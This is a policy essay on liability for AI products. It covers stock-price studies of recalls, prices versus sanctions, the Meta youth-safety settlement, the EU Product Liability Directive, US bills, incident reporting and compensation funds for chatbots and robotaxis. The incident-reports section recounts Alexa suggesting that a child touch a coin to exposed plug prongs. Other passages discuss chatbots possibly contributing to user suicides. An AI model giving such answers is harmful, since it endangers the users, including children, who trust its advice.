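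Share prices provide another measure, because investors try to estimate all the future costs of a recall. Suppose a company worth $10 billion loses 5% of its value, or $500 million, when it announces a recall. If repairs will cost $50 million and lawsuits $150 million, investors expect the damage to its reputation to cost roughly the remaining $300 million. Jarrell and Peltzman compared losses this way in a 1985 study of drug and car recalls, and found that shareholders lost far more than the direct cost of the recalls. But Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly re-examined the car recalls in 1988 and found little evidence of significant losses. The reputational cost therefore seems to vary a great deal, and a routine recall may cost a carmaker almost nothing beyond the repairs.

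A firm's concern for its reputation probably protects strangers less than customers. Polinsky and Shavell note that Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion to $23.6 billion in the quarter after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but this is only an illustration, because revenue also depends on the price of oil. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly's 2005 study of environmental violations provides better evidence. Companies lost market value when their violations became public, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, so investors apparently expected customers to keep buying from companies that had harmed other people.

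An AI company could therefore expect to lose more subscribers if its chatbot harms users than if it defames a stranger or helps a user attack one. By Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning, liability is most useful when the victims are strangers, but OpenAI argues that it had no duty to the victims in those cases. Robotaxis may be an exception, because Cruise's passengers could easily imagine themselves as the pedestrian. In any case, the state took the cars off the road, rather than customers.

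### What carries over to AI?

None of these studies covers AI, so each one has to support an inference by analogy:

| Finding | Closest case in AI | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals became less safe after caps on damages | Chatbots that discuss health or suicide | Moderate. Few victims claim in either case, and the defendant holds most of the records. |
| Workers' compensation reduced deaths | Robotaxis | Moderate. Victims know what hit them. For chatbots it is weak, because cause is so hard to prove. |
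| Owners of old planes took more care when they couldn't sue | Businesses that operate AI agents | Weak. A business might supervise its agents more closely, but a distressed teenager doesn't plan around a lawsuit. |
| Liability kept old planes flying | Users who move to free models with fewer safeguards | Weak. The parallel is with home-built planes, and nobody knows how many users would switch. |
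| Suppliers' liability reduced innovation in implants | Model makers that forbid medical uses | Moderate. A maker can earn very little from a clinic and still face a large claim. |

Polinsky and Shavell's uneasy case applies only partly to chatbots, because it depends on strong regulation and well-informed customers, and wide use alone is not enough. Chatbots are among the most widely used products in the world, and reporters watch them closely. But no American agency has to approve a chatbot before its release, as the Food and Drug Administration does with a drug, and users have no equivalent of car crash-test ratings to consult. The argument fits a bank that tests a model for months before buying it much better than it fits a lonely person using a free companion app.

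Central updates should make an AI company respond to liability faster than an aircraft manufacturer could. A repair can reach every user within days, so the company saves on almost all future claims, not just those over new units. This inference is fairly strong for flaws that a company can patch and weaker for flaws that need a better model. Old downloaded models are more like old planes, because the developer can't change them.

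Detailed records of use strengthen a company's incentive to fix a flaw it knows about. If its logs show that it knew about a dangerous answer for three months and could have corrected it in a day, a jury is unlikely to believe that a fix was impractical. Tesla and OpenAI changed their products while cases against them were pending, which fits this reasoning, though regulators and bad publicity could also explain the changes.

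However, easy repairs can weaken the incentive to look for flaws before release. Suppose testing that would find a flaw costs $20 million, while waiting for users to reveal it leads to ten injuries. If 10% of the victims claim and the average payout is $2 million, the company pays $2 million. It saves $18 million by releasing the product and repairing it afterwards, but the ten victims together lose $50 million. Even a company with an excellent record of fixing its product quickly could be behaving this way.

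## Can regulators or compensation funds do better than lawsuits?

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter, 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. A firm that skips $20 million of testing because ten injuries will cost it only $2 million is doing something the law permits. A regulator could forbid it by requiring the tests before release.

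On the teaching site Living Economics, a summary of Cooter's article compares parking fines with penalties for drunk driving. Courts rarely raise a parking fine for repeat offenders, so it works as a price that drivers can weigh against the convenience. The penalty for drunk driving is a sanction, and courts do raise it for repeat offenders because drivers aren't supposed to weigh it that way. By this distinction, compensation is a price, since it depends on the victim's loss, and punitive damages are closer to a sanction.

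Regulators need different knowledge to charge a firm for injuries than to order a fix. Suppose a fix costs $50 million a year and prevents fifty injuries, each causing a $5 million loss. The firm will make the fix if each injury costs it more than $1 million. A regulator could charge $5 million per injury and let the firm decide, but if the regulator underestimated the harm and charged $800,000, the firm would refuse. Ordering the fix and threatening a $500 million fine would work even if the regulator had a poor estimate of the harm. However, the same threat would also make the firm spend $400 million on a fix that prevented only $250 million of harm. A firm charged $5 million per injury would turn that fix down.

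Prices work best when officials can measure the harm and firms know more than officials do about the cost of preventing it, while sanctions work best when officials know what a careful firm would do. With chatbots, officials often can't measure the harm and don't know what a careful firm would do, but some precautions, such as showing a suicide helpline, cost firms so little that requiring them carries little risk.

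The fine also has to be large enough to make up for weak enforcement. The $50 million fix saves the firm $10 million in payouts, so the fix has a net cost of $40 million. If the firm had a 30% chance of getting caught, a $100 million fine would cost it $30 million on average, and it could save money by skipping the fix and risking the fine.

### The day-care experiment

A small penalty can even make people behave worse. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that closed at 4 p.m. When parents were late, a teacher had to stay with their children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Then six centres, chosen at random, began charging 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were ten or more minutes late. The centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another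 four.

| Average late pickups per centre each week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centres with the fine and stayed high after it ended.

The parents' contracts didn't specify a penalty for lateness, so parents might have feared that the centre would expel their child if they were late too often. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the fine showed parents they faced nothing worse, and that parents still knew this after the fine ended. The fine was also low, about what a babysitter would have charged for half an hour, and parents seldom came later than that. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have kept everyone punctual.

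The experiment offers only limited evidence about companies. It covered ten small centres in one part of one city, and the parents probably knew the teachers they kept waiting. A company's managers seldom meet the people its product injures, and they already expect to pay for some injuries, so a fine would displace less goodwill.

The explanation about information applies better to chatbot makers. No court appears to have held one liable for a death, so these companies don't know how large the worst award would be. If a company believes each case carries a 10% chance of a $50 million award and otherwise expects to pay nothing, its expected cost is $5 million per case. A law that replaced lawsuits with a fixed payment of $1 million per death would cut that cost by 80%, even though it might look strict.

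### Orders to change the product

Courts can order a firm to stop doing harm, but they sometimes let it pay instead. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), neighbours of a cement plant near Albany asked New York's courts to stop its dust and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the trial court had put the neighbours' permanent losses at $185,000. The state's highest court let the plant keep running if it paid them. A dissenting judge objected that this amounted to licensing a continuing wrong.

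People who sue over an injury usually want compensation rather than an order to change the product, which would mostly protect others. Governments are more likely to seek such orders. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company's system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and paying the people it had embarrassed would not have lifted the ban.

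Recalls work in a similar way for cars. Once NHTSA, the car-safety regulator, establishes that a car has a safety defect, the manufacturer must offer to repair it for free, even if settling with the people who crash would cost less. But establishing a defect can take a long time. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving began in October 2024 and was still under way in July 2026. No American agency has an established power to recall a chatbot.

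A regulator that can suspend a licence can act much faster than a court, as California did when it took Cruise's robotaxis off the road. Chatbots don't need a licence, but Italy's data-protection authority achieved much the same effect in 2023 by ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer information about privacy. The block also cut off everyone in Italy who had been using ChatGPT safely.

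### Meta's settlement with the states

Governments can also demand changes as part of a settlement. In 2023, thirty-three states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that it had designed features that led children to use its platforms compulsively, had misled the public about the risks, and had illegally collected data on children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with a wider group of 51 attorneys general, including those of Washington, D.C., and several territories.

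Under the settlement, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion and up to $17.1 billion, according to Kerr County Lead's *Federal judge approves Meta settlement sending over $1 billion to Texas*. Some reports give a total of $18 billion because they include a separate deal with Texas, as ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta Settlement Built an Age Assurance Architecture* explains. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) says the payments will run over ten years and lists the required changes. For users under 18, these include:

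- a daily limit of two hours and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift
- no notifications by default at night or during school hours
- no display of the number of likes, and no filters that imitate cosmetic procedures
- the option of a feed that no algorithm has personalised
- a response within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content

Meta must also detect users under 18 and remove children under 13. An independent auditor with access to its systems and staff will report to a committee of attorneys general and publish summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The courts can enforce the terms, most of which last ten years.

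The required changes will probably affect Meta's conduct more than the money will. Even the maximum payment averages $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of about $200 billion. The announced terms don't tie the payments to how many more teenagers Meta's products harm, so paying them gives Meta no reason to prevent the next injury. By contrast, the 1998 tobacco settlement tied payments partly to how many cigarettes the companies sold. Meta's time limits reduce the use that earns it advertising revenue, so it might never have adopted them just to save on payouts.

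A settlement with one firm also doesn't bind its rivals. Meta has called on TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same measures because teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If other platforms accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit will fall to one hour and the night-time block will grow from six hours to nine. Part of the settlement money also seems to depend on their acceptance, since Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Meta would ever owe the contingent payments when the other companies weren't parties to the case (Daily Journal). Each firm loses fewer customers when a rule applies to the whole industry than when it applies to that firm alone, and an industry-wide rule protects more people.

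The judge was also concerned about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them, but she approved the settlement on the day the parties announced it. Meta still faces thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Besides obeying the order, it may therefore have to pay for past injuries.

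The states suing OpenAI could seek a similar settlement, but a list of banned features might soon be out of date for a product that changes every few months. An order could instead require a result, such as a maximum share of unsafe answers in a test that an auditor designs and keeps secret. The company could then choose the cheapest way to achieve it.

### The European directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it more expensive for firms to pay for harms, but it doesn't order any particular change to their products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The original text covered only products placed on the market after that date, which would have excluded products released on 9 December itself. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

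Many EU states will be late in implementing the revised Product Liability Directive. In June about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), and by August only a few had finished. A directive binds governments, so a victim generally can't enforce it against a private company until the state has implemented it. Someone injured in a late state may have to rely on the old national law, though they might be able to sue the state for the compensation they lost because of the delay.

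A chatbot released before 9 December stays under the old rules until its maker changes it substantially, which will happen soon for most chatbots. Inside Privacy notes that the new rules cover psychological harm as well as physical injury. They don't cover purely financial losses, so Jake Moffatt's claim over an airfare would have to rest on other law.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes another change, which gives claimants access to evidence. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the firm refuses. This should raise the claim rate, since the best evidence about a chatbot is usually in the firm's files. But at an average payout of $2 million, the firm in the running example would make the $50 million fix only if the claim rate rose from 10% to 50%, and European courts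 usually award less than American ones. The directive may therefore do more to compensate victims than to prompt expensive fixes.

### American proposals

American courts still mostly decide the law on AI liability. If courts consider AI socially useful, law professor Ryan Calo expects them to be reluctant to hold its makers strictly liable, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Victims would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Anat Lior, another law professor, points out that victims won't always need the company's internal data to show this. If a robotaxi runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone.

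Bills in Congress would push the law in different directions:

| Proposal | Effect on AI companies |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate, 2025) | Would treat AI systems as products and let victims and states sue under federal law |
| RISE Act (Senate, 2025) | Would protect developers from many suits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers publish certain technical information |
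| Senate bill on children's online safety | Would require covered platforms to take reasonable care over features that increase minors' use |
| KIDS Act (passed by the House) | Omits that duty of care |

Axios wrote in August 2026 that the main federal law on AI so far was one against publishing intimate images without consent. States have moved faster. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

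The RISE Act uses the strategy that Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, calls the carrot: immunity from lawsuits in exchange for measures such as audits and disclosure. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers several such bargains, including one in which developers accept a regulator in return for firm limits on liability. But immunity is worth only as much to a firm as the lawsuits would otherwise cost it. The firm in the running example expects to pay $20 million a year, so it wouldn't volunteer for a $50 million fix even for complete immunity. A government that offers this bargain before courts have made AI companies pay much will get little safety in return.

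Hyperdimensional's more original idea is to let AI companies and their business customers divide the risk by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms for each use. A company might offer a florist generous cover and a hospital much less. Companies that took part would be immune from tort claims. A commenter objects that the hardest cases involve strangers who never signed a contract. The essay suggests that the contracts could provide for bystanders, but neither party would have much reason to be generous to them, so lawmakers would have to set a minimum.

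Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020), in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*, propose a different limit. They would add the social benefits of AI, U, to the Hand formula, so that a firm is negligent only if

P × L > B + U.

The new formula could excuse firms that skip worthwhile precautions. Suppose a chatbot brings society $1 billion of benefits a year, and a $5 million repair would prevent $250 million of harm without reducing those benefits. The firm could leave out the repair, because $250 million is less than $1.005 billion, the sum of the benefits and the repair cost. If a precaution does make the product less useful, that loss is already part of the precaution's cost, B.

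### Incident reports

Regulators can't act on failures they never hear about. In December 2021, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa suggested that a child touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. Haykel recounts that Amazon quickly blocked similar answers after the story reached the news. If the child's mother hadn't overheard the suggestion, Amazon might not have learned of the danger until a child got hurt.

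NHTSA has required makers of automated cars to report certain crashes since 2021. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But the law mainly covers catastrophes, stolen models and loss of control, so a developer wouldn't ordinarily have to report a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. From July 2027, another California law will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those figures will be hard to interpret, because a company that gets better at recognising distress will report more referrals.

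A duty to report known incidents can also reward a company for not looking for them. Regulators can reduce this problem by requiring tests or sending auditors. Lawmakers could also bar victims from using the reports as evidence in claims for damages, as federal law already does with the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the causes of accidents.

### The vaccine injury fund

A government that sets up a no-fault fund accepts that a useful product will injure a few people, and pays them without asking who was careless. Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping-cough vaccine had driven up its price and threatened the supply. A tax on each dose finances the fund. The rate is 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents, so a combined shot against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25. The programme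 presumes that a vaccine caused an injury if the injury is listed in an official table and appeared within a set time. For any other injury, the claimant has to prove the cause.

By 2025 the programme had decided about 25,000 claims, paid roughly half of them, and awarded around $5 billion. In recent decades it has compensated about one person for every million doses distributed. A million doses bring in at least $750,000, while the average award has been a little over $400,000, so the fund has built up a surplus of several billion dollars.

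The federal vaccine injury program has served claimants less well. The 1986 law that created it set a target of 240 days for a decision, but most claims take years, partly because only eight officials, called special masters, decide them. The law also capped awards at $250,000 for a death and $250,000 for pain and suffering, and Congress had not raised either cap by 2025.

The tax gives manufacturers no reason to make safer vaccines, because it doesn't depend on how many people a vaccine injures. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law also bars lawsuits over a vaccine's design. That leaves vaccine safety mostly to the Food and Drug Administration, which has to approve each vaccine before it goes on sale. A similar fund for chatbots would lack this safeguard, because no regulator has to approve a chatbot before its release.

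### A levy that depends on the harm rate

A fund can preserve the incentive to prevent injuries if it charges more for dangerous products. Suppose ten chatbot firms each have a billion uses and a hundred injuries a year, and a fund pays every victim $5 million. The fund needs $5 billion a year, which it could raise with a flat levy of 50 cents per use. If one firm halved its injuries, the fund would save $250 million and could reduce the levy to 47.5 cents. That firm would save only $25 million, and its rivals would save the rest, so it would not spend $50 million on the fix.

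If each firm instead paid its own harm rate multiplied by $5 million, the safer firm's levy would fall from 50 cents to 25. That firm would save $250 million and make the fix. Even if only 40% of victims applied to the fund and the levy covered only their payments, the firm would save $100 million. The fund could also charge for victims who never applied, if audits or surveys gave it a reasonable estimate of their number.

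Small firms are harder to charge fairly. A firm that injures an average of one person a year will injure nobody in about 37% of years and two or more people in about 26%. A levy based only on last year's injuries would punish firms for bad luck. The fund could instead base 30% of the levy on a firm's own record and 70% on the industry average. Workers' compensation insurers similarly blend an employer's record with its industry's. The large firm in the example would still save about $92 million by making the fix.

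Erdélyi and Erdélyi reach a similar conclusion from the guarantee schemes that protect bank customers. Risk-based contributions discourage carelessness better than flat ones, but they cost more to administer. Erdélyi and Erdélyi would make contributions compulsory, because the least reliable firms would be the most eager to join a voluntary scheme.

### Would a fund work for AI?

Erdélyi and Erdélyi propose a fund that would work alongside the courts, mainly for victims of failures that nobody could have foreseen or that would cost too much to litigate. They also describe legal scholar Tracy Pearl's proposal for a fund to cover crashes involving automated cars. Buyers and sellers would pay a tax on each car, and NHTSA would run the fund. Victims could choose between the fund and a lawsuit. Manufacturers could join only if they shared data and took part in efforts to improve their designs.

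Such a fund could work well for robotaxis. A crash victim usually knows what happened, the company records every mile, and the fund could charge each company a levy per mile based on the injuries its cars cause. Victims would get their money sooner, and less of it would go to lawyers. The fund would also produce a count of injuries, which regulators need and lawsuits seldom provide.

But a fund may make it harder to learn why people got hurt. Pearl's requirement to share data would help, but an administrator who only has to decide whether a car injured someone has little reason to investigate which fixes the company rejected. Victims may also value a public hearing, which a fund doesn't normally provide. And a company might reasonably regard the levy as permission to cause injuries. Lawmakers could reduce these problems by still letting victims sue over reckless conduct and keeping the regulator's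 power to order a recall.

Chatbots are a much harder case, because a no-fault fund would still have to decide which deaths they caused. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, it would cause about 720 deaths a year, on top of some 72,000 that would have happened anyway. A fund that paid the family of every user who died by suicide would make 99% of its payments for deaths that ChatGPT hadn't caused, and a change to the product that prevented all 720 would reduce OpenAI's levy by only about 1%. If the fund instead required proof that ChatGPT had caused the death, families would face much the same dispute as they do in court.

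Collecting the levy would also be difficult. The fund could charge OpenAI for each use of ChatGPT, but nobody counts how often people use models they run on their own computers. If the levy made commercial chatbots more expensive, some users would move to these models, which may have fewer safeguards.

A narrower fund could cover physical injuries caused directly by a recorded answer, such as a wrong dose of a common medicine. Doctors could often establish the cause from the conversation and the medical record, and the company could see from the payments which answers to correct first. Families would still have to sue over suicides and delusions.
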